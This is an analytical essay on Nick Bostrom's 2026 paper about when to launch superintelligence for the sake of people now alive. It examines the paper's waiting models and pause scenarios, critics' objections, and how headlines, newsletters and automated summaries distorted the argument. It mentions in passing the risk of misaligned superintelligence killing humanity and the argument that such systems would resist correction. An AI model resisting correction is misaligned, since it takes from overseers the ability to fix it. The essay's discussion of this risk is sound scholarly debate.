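Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between then and large-scale deployment. He assumes that safety work goes fastest at the start of Phase 2. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can study it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. Progress then slows because they solve the easiest problems first.

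| Stage | Length | Risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Just after AGI | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Next | 1 year | 25% |
| Next | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Afterwards | no limit | 2% |

Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk today is 50 per cent, and the slower rates apply. The risk falls to about 39 per cent by the time AGI arrives, to 27 per cent after the first 3.6 months of the pause, and to 20 per cent a year later, when people launch in Bostrom's model. The 16-month pause removes more risk than the five years before it.

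Across the 56 combinations of eight scenarios and seven starting risks, the best choice in 12 is to launch as soon as AGI is ready. In the other 44 it is to pause, never for longer than 6.3 years. In 32 of those, the pause ends exactly when one of the assumed stages does, at 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. So the finding that a pause should last months or a few years largely reflects the schedule Bostrom assumed. He gives sensible reasons for the schedule but no measurements, and a reader who thinks the burst of progress will take three years should expect different pauses.

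Next, Bostrom lets the decision-maker choose the length of both phases. AGI can arrive earlier than it would by default, even immediately, and a pause can follow. Six of the eight scenarios leave room to speed up AGI, and in 34 of their 42 cells the best launch comes before the date when AGI would have arrived by default. In the cells with high starting risks and AGI five years away, the best launch comes after that date.

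In one of these cells, AGI is ten years away, the risk starts at 20 per cent, and safety work removes 10 per cent of it a year. If people can't change the arrival date, the model's best policy is to pause for 3.6 months after AGI arrives and launch with a risk of about 5 per cent. If they can, the best policy is to get AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch nine years earlier with a risk of about 10 per cent. This is better in the model because avoiding nine years of ordinary deaths outweighs the extra five percentage points of risk. The model also assumes that rushing doesn't slow safety work, which is doubtful if the same companies do both. Bostrom thinks the arrival date is hard to change much, since it depends on technical difficulty and competition, and that small changes to the pause would plausibly matter more.

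In a further model, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The risk when AGI arrives could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, and tests provide evidence about which it is. A system with a 20 per cent risk fails one test in five, so the tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results rather than a fixed date. Testing lengthens the average wait in four of the eight scenarios and shortens it in the other four. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

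### Who gains from an early launch?

The best launch date differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year wait, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. People with hard lives also have less to lose. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should also favour one.

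Bostrom considers the view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little. On this view, the best wait for superintelligence would be significantly longer. He rejects it because old age today brings illness, pain and loneliness, which he supposes superintelligence would cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

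### What the paper leaves out

Bostrom sets several things aside:

- The impersonal view. He leaves it for future work, which, he warns on the forum, "might never get done".
- "Arcane" matters that he considers relevant and important, including simulations, aliens, infinite ethics and digital minds with moral status.
- Who benefits for reasons other than timing. The leading country or the developers might gain far more than everyone else.
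- Who controls the date. The models assume that someone can simply choose one, and nobody can.

On the forum, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and says that finding the best overall timeline would require considering other important factors. He ends the paper by stating that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". For readers who still want a practical summary, he offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI, then being prepared to slow down during the final scaling-up and deployment, when a short pause could do the most good.

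Bostrom argues that the effects of a pause depend heavily on how it comes about, and he lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or push the work into military programmes or less careful countries. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A short pause might also become permanent, because people who have resolved to launch may put it off each time the day comes.

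Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using its own lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But current leads last only a few months. He sees more danger in a government moratorium and thinks a worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, though he thinks the United States and China might be able to suspend large training runs together for a limited time. These warnings are fair, but he doesn't give a similar list of risks for "swift to harbor". Speeding up AI could also backfire, for instance by intensifying a race in which no developer can risk pausing at the end.

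### Do people want only more years?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected under Bostrom's forum post that the models leave out much of what living people want, such as for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people want these things. He replied that concern for children and grandchildren favours a later launch, but concern for parents and grandparents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. The wish for humanity to continue belongs to the analysis he had put off.

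The cancelling works only among people who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström points out that it doesn't cover his own concern for future generations. He also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

Even a little concern for future generations would make the wait much longer. The commenter who programmed the waiting model asked what happens if people will give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20 per cent starting risk and 10 per cent safety progress, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch falls from 18.6 per cent to about 6. Life expectancy changes so little over that decade that almost any other moral concern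 can decide the date. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes the short waits as advice, although the mathematics is still correct.

Oliver Habryka of LessWrong attacked the person-affecting view itself. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he argued, they would have risked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments also put little weight on people who might exist in the distant future. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive has a happy life. He is right about that difference, but Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. Bostrom treats it as part of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each get some weight. Their main disagreement is over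 how much weight the view deserves, which the paper's models can't settle.

### Who agreed to the operation?

Häggström argues that launching superintelligence, like performing surgery, requires informed consent, and complains that Bostrom never mentions it. Requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, so Häggström proposes requiring it from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

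Kulveit had made the related point that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that studying the trade-offs can inform the choice, whoever ought to make it, and that the real decision will probably come from processes that are not "maximally legitimate" anyway. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation but not of the comparison, because a heart patient risks only their own life. By Bostrom's own account, the old and the young have conflicting interests over the launch date, so any date would expose some people to the risk sooner than is good for them.

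### The footnote about the fraction killed

Bostrom uses P(doom) for the risk of extinction alone, but he adds in a footnote that one could, more generally, take it as the expected fraction of humanity that dies at the launch. (He also notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. The tolerable chance of misalignment could therefore be higher than the tolerable P(doom), perhaps as high as 100 per cent.)

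A reader of Bostrom's forum post pointed out that the now-or-never model gives the same score to a launch with a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone as to an offer to kill 97 per cent of people for certain and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. People get 42 years on average either way. Most people would find the offer monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the launch, since it guarantees survivors who could have descendants.

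Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to judge killing a random group of people differently from allowing technological progress to continue. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The reader accepted that inequality matters but said the same comparison works for the later models, with a smaller risk in place of 97 per cent.

The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die matters ethically, but it matters somewhat less when the people launching the system know the odds. The example also shows that the person-affecting view omits future people. If only the living count, extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves.

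### Could people live longer without superintelligence?

The 1,400-year figure also depends on everyone receiving treatment. One commenter asked what happens if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires get it. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and hardly any risk would be worth taking. Others noted that the models count deaths but leave out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

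The 40-year figure in the calculation is uncertain too. Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough, from ordinary medicine or from AI well short of superintelligence, could make it best to launch considerably later. If we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for a very safe launch might make sense, because most of us would still be alive then.

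Bostrom tests an extreme case in which death rates fall to the 1-in-1,400 level as soon as AGI exists. With AGI five years away, slow safety progress and an 80 per cent starting risk, the best pause grows from 2.2 years to 7.4 years. If the discount rate is also 1.5 per cent instead of 3, the best pause grows to 22.2 years.

A commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is. The main tables keep the death rate fixed until the launch, which amounts to giving the breakthrough no chance. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far and that expensive treatments would spread slowly. He thought AI might speed the research up before superintelligence arrives, which would be another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. A reader who expects large gains from medicine by mid-century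 has reason to favor a longer wait than the main tables give, but can't work out how much longer from the paper because Bostrom gave no probability.

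## How did the paper come to be reported as a call to speed up AI?

Bostrom's paper came out in early 2026. By the end of May, one writer had described it as a reason to "go for it", another as "AI accelerationism", and a third as a claim that human extinction is a risk "we have to take". Each left out different conditions of the paper's argument, and Bostrom's own abstract had already omitted some of them. Commentators had also been saying since 2023 that Bostrom was changing sides, so many readers were ready to see the paper as part of that change.

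### The abstract

The economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted Bostrom's abstract with almost no comment, so its readers got his own wording. The abstract keeps much of the paper's content. In it, Bostrom names the person-affecting stance, sets aside "simulation hypotheses and other arcane considerations", and includes the late pause and the motto about harbours and berths. He qualifies the main claims with "often" and "for many parameter settings".

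But he doesn't explain "person-affecting", so readers who don't know the term can't tell that the calculation leaves out future generations. He also omits the disclaimer that the analysis does not on its own support any policy. The disclaimer comes only at the end of the paper, so anyone who worked from the abstract alone would have missed it.

The abstract is also slightly lopsided. It opens with an unconditional comparison to risky surgery. It closes with a warning that badly implemented pauses "could do more harm than good", but includes no similar warning about developing AI quickly but badly.

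### A newsletter heading

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in February 2026 in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, which many people who work on AI read. He headed the item "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Underneath, in smaller type, he added that a pause might make sense at the very end, but that it's risky.

His text is more careful than his heading. He names the two quantities that matter most in Bostrom's models, the risk that superintelligence kills everyone and the rate at which safety research reduces it. He quotes Bostrom's finding that the best wait is longer when the starting risk is higher, and is typically "a single-digit number of years". He also quotes the motto in full and adds his own criticism, that timing a late pause is like catching a falling knife. A subscriber who read the whole item would know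 that Bostrom sees a use for slowing down near the end.

The same subscriber probably wouldn't realise that the paper counts only people now alive. Clark mentions "all the humans alive today" but doesn't add that Bostrom excludes everyone else on purpose. He also quotes Bostrom praising superintelligence for saving existing people and for safeguarding the long-term flourishing of intelligent life from Earth. This makes the exclusion harder to notice, because the quotation includes a benefit that Bostrom leaves out of his calculations.

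Clark also writes that every moment wasted in deploying superintelligence increases human suffering. That is true only when launching immediately is the best choice. In many of Bostrom's cases, people do better if the launch is delayed for more safety work.

Clark calls Bostrom "quite skeptical" of pauses and lists four ways a pause could go wrong. He leaves out the kind of pause Bostrom is most comfortable with, in which a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions.

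The heading drops the conditions and also changes the question. Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if only people alive now count, while "We should go for it" answers whether anyone should build it at all.

### A critic's label

Häggström had thought of Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, and found the paper "a bit of a shock". He grouped it with an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and wrote that both men argue for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. He summarised Bostrom as mostly in favour of "rushing ahead towards superintelligence".

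Häggström is more exact than Clark about whose welfare counts. He quotes Bostrom's distinction between the person-affecting and impersonal views, and he explains the words "existing people" and "mundane" in the subtitle. He also says that Bostrom still believes AI could plausibly cause extinction. As Häggström describes it, Bostrom reaches his conclusion by weighing large gains for people alive today against a large risk.

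Häggström mentions neither the late pause between AGI and full deployment nor the advice to be "slow to berth", so a reader who knew only his essay would think Bostrom wanted speed from start to finish. He accurately reports that Bostrom's calculations sometimes favour launching immediately at a 95 per cent risk of doom, but he doesn't mention that in the basic waiting model this happens only when safety work makes practically no progress.

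Häggström noticed that the paper considers only existing people, but he doesn't think this excuses Bostrom, and calls it "a kind of deniability clause". He argues that Bostrom can publish calculations that make an early launch look attractive and then answer objections by saying he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Philosophers call this tactic motte-and-bailey, where a person makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for what he publishes first and what he puts off, particularly if misaligned superintelligence may arrive before he writes the rest.

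That is a reasonable complaint about priorities, and Bostrom strengthens it by admitting that the impersonal analysis may never get done. The complaint also means that the label "accelerationism" was a considered judgement here, not a careless reading.

In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström had already written that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking literally an earlier claim of Bostrom's, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The figure is so large because it includes the enormous number of people who might live in the future. A politician who believed it would accept almost any sacrifice to avoid extinction. Taking the 2026 models literally might instead lead a politician to accept a high risk of extinction for the sake of people now alive.

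### The WIRED interview and Futurism's headline

In May 2026, Steven Levy interviewed Bostrom for WIRED in a piece titled *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*. The technology site Futurism then ran a story by Jon Christian that relied on long quotations from the interview, under a headline in which the "Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis" warns that human extinction is "a Risk We Have to Take".

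Christian quotes Bostrom calling himself a "fretful optimist" and complaining about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Bostrom had written in his paper that one "could equally maintain" that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He put this more strongly to Levy, calling it "even more probable".

Levy objected that in the extinction case nobody new is born either, which is a big difference. He was right, because "everyone dies" is used in two senses in the comparison. It can mean that humanity ends, or that each person now alive eventually dies while their children and grandchildren carry on. These outcomes are about equally bad only if people not yet born don't count.

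Bostrom stated that condition in his answer. He said he had been very concerned about extinction, but in this paper he was "looking at a different question": what would be best for people who exist now. For them, he said, life expectancy would seem to go up "even if it is quite risky".

The most important condition therefore appears in Bostrom's own words midway through Christian's story, but the headline omits it. The headline also turns a risk that may be worth accepting into one that people are obliged to accept, which is a stronger claim than any in the paper or the quoted parts of the interview.

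Christian makes a different mistake in his own summary, where he writes that Bostrom argues that advanced AI "may well result in the extinction of humankind". Bostrom may believe this, but he doesn't argue for it in the paper. He treats the starting risk as an input to his models and tries low values as well as high ones.

Christian then wonders what the paper means if we already live in a simulation, and whether an AI that wiped us out would simulate its ancestors. Bostrom had excluded such questions in the paper's abstract. Futurism presumably included them because most of its readers know him for the simulation argument.

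### Summaries by machine

Automated news sites rewrote the WIRED interview within days. On 8 May, aiflow's *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’* (2026) opened its "AI Article Analysis" by crediting Bostrom with a "comprehensive vision" and a "conceptual framework" that "appears to grapple with" questions of human purpose. The paragraph could have been written from the title alone, and it hedges on a point that reading the interview should have settled.

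A day later, AIStart's *Nick Bostrom Proposes Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'* (2026) described a more definite plan, in which superintelligent systems do virtually all the work and people retire for good. AIStart also attributes to Bostrom a quotation about freeing humanity from toil, but it does not appear in Christian's long extracts from the same interview and needs to be checked against WIRED before it is repeated as Bostrom's. Both sites present an argument about accepting a risk of human extinction as a plan for giving up work, and neither opens with the timing paper or its trade-off between extinction and longer lives.

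The third example, PulseAugur's *Nick Bostrom shifts from AI doomer to 'fretful optimist' on AI's future*, is better. In its summary, which the site attributes to Google's Gemini, annihilation by AI "might be acceptable if AI could potentially extend human lifespans indefinitely". This is more qualified than Futurism's headline, but it gives the wrong condition. The result doesn't require endless life, since 20 extra years are enough in the simplest model. It does require the assumption that only living people count, which Gemini left out of the sentence. Three examples can't show how often machines make such mistakes, but a machine summary is not always worse than a human headline.

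Bostrom then reached a much larger audience in July 2026, when he appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. The late pause reappears in Shortform's *#2525*, a written summary of the episode. In it, Bostrom suggests that a brief, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could "vastly improve safety outcomes", although he doubts that commercial and national-security pressures would allow it. Someone who read only that passage would think he supported slowing AI down.

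### What each version kept

The table compares the paper with the versions that retell its argument directly. The row for WIRED covers only the passages that Christian quotes.

| Version | Whose welfare counts? | How large a risk? | Is the late pause there? | Conditional, or all things considered? | Is the policy disclaimer there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | People now alive | Up to 97% in the simplest model | Yes | Conditional | Yes |
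| Bostrom's abstract at Marginal Revolution | People now alive, in technical language | "Even high catastrophe probabilities" | Yes | Conditional | No |
| Clark | People alive today, without saying that others are excluded | "Non-zero" | Yes | All things considered in the heading, conditional in the text | No |
| Häggström | People now alive, with the passage quoted | Up to 95% in some cases | No | Treated as a recommendation, though he notes that results vary | Only as an excuse he expects Bostrom to make |
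| Bostrom to WIRED | People now alive | "Quite risky" | No | Conditional | No |
| Christian's headline | "We" | Extinction, with no probability | No | All things considered | No |
| PulseAugur's sentence on the paper | Not stated | "Annihilation", with no probability | No | Conditional, on a different condition | No |

Of these versions, only the abstract has both the limit to living people and the late pause. Clark kept the pause but blurred the limit, while Häggström kept the limit but blurred the pause. A reader would have needed both of their accounts to get the outline of the argument, and most people would not have read both.

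The line about everyone dying if nobody builds superintelligence spread much more widely. Clark and Häggström both quote it, and Bostrom repeated it to Levy. It is short, responds to a well-known book title, and can be understood without the models.

Clark's phrase makes Bostrom's argument sound much milder than it is, as the 97 per cent in the first row shows. A risk of one in a million is also "non-zero", and hardly anyone would refuse a cure for ageing because of a risk that small. A reader who agreed with Clark's summary might have been appalled by Bostrom's tables. Häggström's 95 per cent makes Bostrom look more reckless, because it is the extreme case without the assumption that produces it.

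### The interview of 2023

Bostrom had already had a similar experience. In November 2023, Florence Read interviewed him for the British opinion site UnHerd. He was then director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024, according to *Media resources and contact information* on his website.

UnHerd titled the video *How AI will lead to tyranny* (2023), presenting as a prediction what Bostrom had raised as a possibility. In the edited transcript that UnHerd also published, he says that a sufficiently powerful regime might use AI to monitor what its citizens think and then, "perhaps, make itself immune to overthrow".

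*Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a detailed LessWrong post about the episode, estimates that the first 80 per cent of the conversation was almost entirely about danger. Bostrom discussed open-source models, whose safeguards users will remove. He then discussed mass surveillance and the difficulty of making a very capable system do what its builders intend, before Read asked about the benefits.

Bostrom replied that it would be "tragic" if humanity never developed advanced AI. He had begun to worry slightly that fear might go too far and end in a "permafrost", a permanent ban that nobody could lift because nobody dared to speak well of AI. He thought this unlikely, though less unlikely than a year earlier. He also said, more than once, that people were not yet worried enough. He wanted concern to rise, but only to the level he thought best, which was "slightly greater than what we currently have".

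Read then asked whether he regretted his focus on risk. "Yeah," he began, then said the problem had been badly neglected, with about 10,000 people building AI and perhaps five thinking about how to control it. Now that others had taken up the problem, he saw less need to add to the concern.

The answer is strange because the reasons he gives explain why the warnings had been needed. They support moving on to other work, but not wishing he had never started. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, which quotes the exchange in full, calls the answer confusing. UnHerd's edited transcript leaves out both the question and the answer, so people who read only the transcript couldn't judge for themselves. The editors also cut a remark in which Bostrom welcomed the new attention to AI's dangers.

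Jordan Chase-Young posted the passage on X with the introduction "FINALLY: AI x-risker Nick Bostrom regrets focusing on AI risk" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He added that Bostrom now worried that a fearful herd would crush AI. The word "regrets" has some basis in Bostrom's "Yeah", but the introduction leaves out that Bostrom wanted more concern and considered an overreaction unlikely. Chase-Young did include a long transcript that contains both points. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* calls his description highly misleading without calling it a lie, which seems about right.

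The introduction spread more widely than the transcript. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the post from Marginal Revolution with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist". The investor Peter Thiel had called Bostrom the Antichrist several times. The writer Louis Anslow said that Bostrom had "broken ranks".

The Daily Beast's opinion piece on the episode, *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*, has a headline that ends "They're Going Too Far" and a subheading about an "about-face". The body of the article doesn't support either. Bostrom is its only supposed convert, and it presents the other two "doomers" it discusses, Yudkowsky and the technology critic Tristan Harris, as people who have admitted nothing. It also reports that Bostrom still thought there was too little concern about AI and considered a permanent ban less likely than AI turning against humanity, views that hardly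 amount to an about-face.

Bostrom's opponents in the argument mostly agreed with what he had said. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the risk of overreaction is real but far smaller than the risk of doing too little. In June 2022, he had written that MIRI's leaders would consider never building AGI the worst catastrophe in history. Bostrom's supposed break with the movement was therefore a view that one of its strictest organisations already held, although he and MIRI disagreed about how likely an overreaction was.

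Even Bensinger, a specialist with every reason to read closely, seems to have picked up an exaggerated version of Bostrom's view. He disagreed with Bostrom's worry that there was "a strong chance we'll overreact", but Bostrom had called overreaction unlikely. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* suggests that the way people presented the interview made the change look bigger than it was.

The 2023 interview also makes the 2026 paper look less sudden. Bostrom told Read that people should think about "optimal trajectories" rather than ask whether a technology is good or bad, and he worried that a decision to wait might last a thousand years. Both ideas return in the paper, but in 2023 he gave a different argument for not waiting too long. He said that a successful superintelligence could protect humanity from later dangers such as engineered diseases and advanced nanotechnology. Humanity would have to survive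 three separate dangers if AI came last, but perhaps only one if it came first. That argument is about the survival of the species, and it works for someone who cares a great deal about future generations, whom the 2026 models leave out.

### Two headlines from one website

Futurism covered Bostrom twice within nine months, and anyone who saw only the headlines would think he had completely changed his mind. In September 2025, Noor Al-Sibai's article *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* drew on an interview Bostrom had given to *The London Standard*. In May 2026, Futurism presented him as someone who thinks extinction is a risk we have to take.

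The first headline misrepresented the story. Directly below it, Futurism printed a shortened quotation from Bostrom, "People will look back on 2025 and shudder in horror," which reads like a prediction of doom. The full sentence, which Al-Sibai gives in the last paragraph, begins "If things go well" and ends "at the lives we lived". Bostrom was imagining people in a much better future who look back with pity on the way we live today.

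The two stories are much more alike than their headlines. Al-Sibai wrote that Bostrom had "changed his tune somewhat", and Christian that he "seems to be changing tack". Both contrast his current view with his 2019 remark that AI was a bigger threat than climate change. Both also use the phrase "fretful optimist". Bostrom had been calling himself that since at least September 2025, but PulseAugur presented it as a new shift in its May 2026 headline.

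The paper gave Christian an argument about how much risk would be worth taking. That was new in May, since the 2025 story has nothing on the subject. Futurism had a real development to report, but the two headlines make it look like a reversal.

### Why both camps want a convert

Other outlets had also suggested in between that Bostrom had changed his mind about AI risk. In July 2024, Nonzero (2024), the journalist Robert Wright's podcast, included a segment called "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?" Another podcast interview, about the book *Deep Utopia*, was titled *AI's Doomsday Philosopher Says Maybe It'll All Be Totally Fine* by Big Technology. Counting the Daily Beast and Futurism, people had announced this change of mind, or at least asked about it, in four successive years, which is a reason to doubt that it happened.

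Readers who have to rely on experts look for signs of sincerity, and someone who retreats from the position that made them famous appears to have little to gain by it. It is also hard to accuse Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, of not understanding the case for worry. If he has abandoned that case, a writer who wants faster progress no longer has to refute it.

The Daily Beast article, for example, accepts Bostrom's judgement only where it suits the article's argument. It praises his fear of a stampede as "refreshing". But when he ranks the danger from AI above the danger of a ban, it dismisses his judgement as "ignorant of history" and calls the risks of superintelligence purely theoretical and fictional.

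People who want AI slowed down value converts for the same reasons. Jacob Coxon's resignation got attention in September 2026 because he had worked for the companies he criticised, and Yoshua Bengio's warnings carry more weight with anyone who knows he was a sceptic in 2015. Losing a convert matters too, as Häggström's reaction to the paper shows. He counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have influenced him most on AI, and he fears that Amodei will read the paper and feel encouraged to go faster. That fear makes sense only if Bostrom's endorsement of speed carries more weight than one from someone who had always wanted it.

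Bostrom's paper gives no reason to think AI is safer. A change of mind is evidence about a danger only if the person has learned something about the danger, and nothing in the paper shows that he has. He doesn't identify a flaw, for example, in the argument that misaligned systems would resist correction. He asks a new question, about what would be best for people now alive, and it has a different answer even if the risk is exactly as high as he thought in 2014.

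The convert story also depends on picturing the debate as a line with "stop" at one end and "go" at the other. During the 2023 episode, the AI safety educator Rob Miles objected to this picture. He expected society to overreact and underreact at the same time, taking dramatic measures that do little good and failing to take simple ones that would help more. Bostrom is also hard to place on the line, because he wants superintelligence eventually, thinks it may kill everyone, and favours slowing down at one stage. A reporter with room for only one of these views will see him as moving towards whichever end he mentioned last.

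*Bostrom Goes Unheard* defends Bostrom against the charge of recanting, but notes that his emphasis has changed substantially since an older question-and-answer session. He said then that humanity should build superintelligence, but "not any time soon". In 2026, he published models in which the best launch date is often within a few years.

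## Is "he wants to accelerate AI" a misreading?

"He wants to accelerate AI" can mean that the models in Bostrom's paper favour reaching AGI sooner than it would otherwise arrive, or that Bostrom himself would recommend this after weighing everything that matters, including future generations. The text supports the first reading well and the second much less.

### Where Bostrom states the limits

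The main restriction is easy to find. Bostrom states it in the subtitle, in the second sentence of the abstract, and in a section on method before the first model. He gives the policy disclaimer twice near the end. The LessWrong post opens with his warning, missing from the copy on his website, that the paper leaves out important factors. When readers objected, he wrote in the comments that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance".

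Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves the impersonal view out of its analysis, but in a footnote he cites his 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, as showing that very long delays can be best on that view if they lower existential risk. A careful reader can therefore learn from the 2026 paper that the answer may reverse once future generations count.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) openly sides with those who favour accelerating AI. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, that delay would hardly reduce the risk, and that technologies mostly become safer through wide use. Bostrom argues for none of this in his paper. He considers starting risks as high as 99 per cent, and in nearly all his scenarios waiting makes a launch safer.

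### Sentences without an "if"

In his conclusion, Bostrom writes that the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence is surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He leaves out a qualification that the analogy needs. It works if the patient is the present population, but it is much weaker if the patient is the species, which isn't dying of old age even if it faces other dangers.

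The restriction to living people comes two sentences earlier in the conclusion, so Bostrom can reasonably say that it still applies, since authors don't normally repeat an assumption in every line. Someone writing a physics textbook can say once that a chapter ignores friction, but would need to mention friction again before advising drivers when to brake, and Bostrom's conclusion does contain advice. In the abstract, though, the surgery comparison comes before the restriction.

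Other passages also make the critics' reading understandable:

- Bostrom objected when a reader called a 97 per cent risk "acceptable", but his own table of those limits has the heading "Acceptable AI-risk".
- He writes that there is "a prioritarian argument for accelerating timelines" beyond what his earlier models suggest. (A prioritarian gives extra weight to the people who are worst off.)
- He says the analysis is relevant to policies such as chip export restrictions and taxes on data centres, because these would probably slow AI down and it would be useful to know whether that is desirable.

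A critic and a defender could each quote Bostrom correctly and still disagree about how sure he is, because two texts labeled "version 1.0" word his claim differently. In the copy on his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the LessWrong post, he writes that this "becomes plausible".

How much of this counts as acceleration depends on how strictly one defines the word. A commenter under Barnett's essay pointed out that an accelerationist, in the literal sense, thinks AI is progressing too slowly and that someone should act to speed it up. Bostrom's advice to "move quickly towards AGI capability" is vaguer, since he may think the current pace is already quick enough. The model in which people can choose the arrival date is more definite, because it usually favours an earlier launch, but Bostrom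 proposes no measure to bring that date forward.

### The argument on LessWrong

Oliver Habryka criticized the paper's presentation in a long exchange under Bostrom's post, arguing that a reasonable paper would have stated its central assumptions up front. "More up front than in the title?" Bostrom asked. Habryka replied that the assumption isn't in the title, because existing people care about the future of humanity. A reader could expect "considerations for existing people" to include that concern, but the models leave it out.

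Habryka is right about the title, and the abstract doesn't help much, because it uses the term "person-affecting" without explaining it. One commenter agreed that Bostrom had signposted the restriction but still wanted him to emphasise and clarify it. Another called the paper "quite dishonest" for not warning readers that most people would find its perspective sociopathic. That goes too far, because Bostrom states his assumption openly in the second sentence.

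Bostrom then brought up his own papers of 2001, 2003 and 2013, which mostly work out what follows from the impersonal view. He said governments are even further from acting on that view, and asked whether Habryka thought those papers deserved the same treatment. He added that working out the implications of a theoretical position is "a very standard thing to do in academic philosophy".

Habryka agreed that such work has value, but he complained that Bostrom strays from the form "if X, then Y" into verdicts that sound as though he had considered everything. His main example was the surgery sentence. He also said that Bostrom never discusses the limitations of the person-affecting view, which is nearly true. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that people may care about possible future generations, but he doesn't weigh the arguments for and against leaving those generations out.

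However, Habryka's standard depends partly on whether a paper's premise is correct, not only on how the paper presents it. He told Bostrom that it is better to argue from a roughly correct premise without defending it than from an obviously incorrect one. A reader who finds the person-affecting view reasonable will therefore see less wrong with how Bostrom wrote the paper. Habryka did insist that he would object just as much to a paper that opposed AI because of job losses and never asked whether job losses are bad.

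One commenter defended the paper without having read it. They had asked the chatbot Claude for its assumptions and received what looked like a correct list in four seconds. They thought the fair criticism was that Bostrom could have foreseen that influencers on Twitter would take things out of context. Habryka told them to read the paper before criticising his criticism, and quoted the surgery sentence. The commenter apologised and admitted they had leaned too far towards thinking the backlash was unjustified, though they still thought that view deserved a little weight. A list of Bostrom's assumptions doesn't show that he sometimes states his conclusions without them.

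Matthew Barnett, who wants faster AI, defended the paper. When a critic brought up a 96 per cent chance of the world ending, Barnett rightly answered that Bostrom doesn't treat such a risk as acceptable overall. The figure comes from the simplest model, and the later ones are more cautious. But Barnett also credited Bostrom with pointing out that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. He left out that, in Bostrom's models, a short pause is usually best for those same people.

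Barnett also suspected that Bostrom, like him, gives substantial weight to person-affecting views. Barnett, who admired the paper, therefore took away much the same message as Häggström, who found it abhorrent. This makes it harder to blame the accelerationist reading on hostility to Bostrom.

### Deniability

The paper's last paragraph contains the best evidence for Häggström's charge that the restriction to existing people is a "deniability clause". Right after the policy disclaimer, Bostrom offers a "possible practical upshot", which begins with moving quickly towards AGI.

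The philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation helps explain why the disclaimer doesn't settle the matter. Grice called what a speaker suggests without saying it an "implicature". In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy student that mentions only good English and regular attendance, and the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding "I don't mean to suggest that". Bostrom's disclaimer cancels the suggestion that people should hurry towards AGI, but his motto then restores it. Most patients would hear a recommendation if a doctor said, "I'm not recommending anything, but if you want a practical upshot, have the operation soon."

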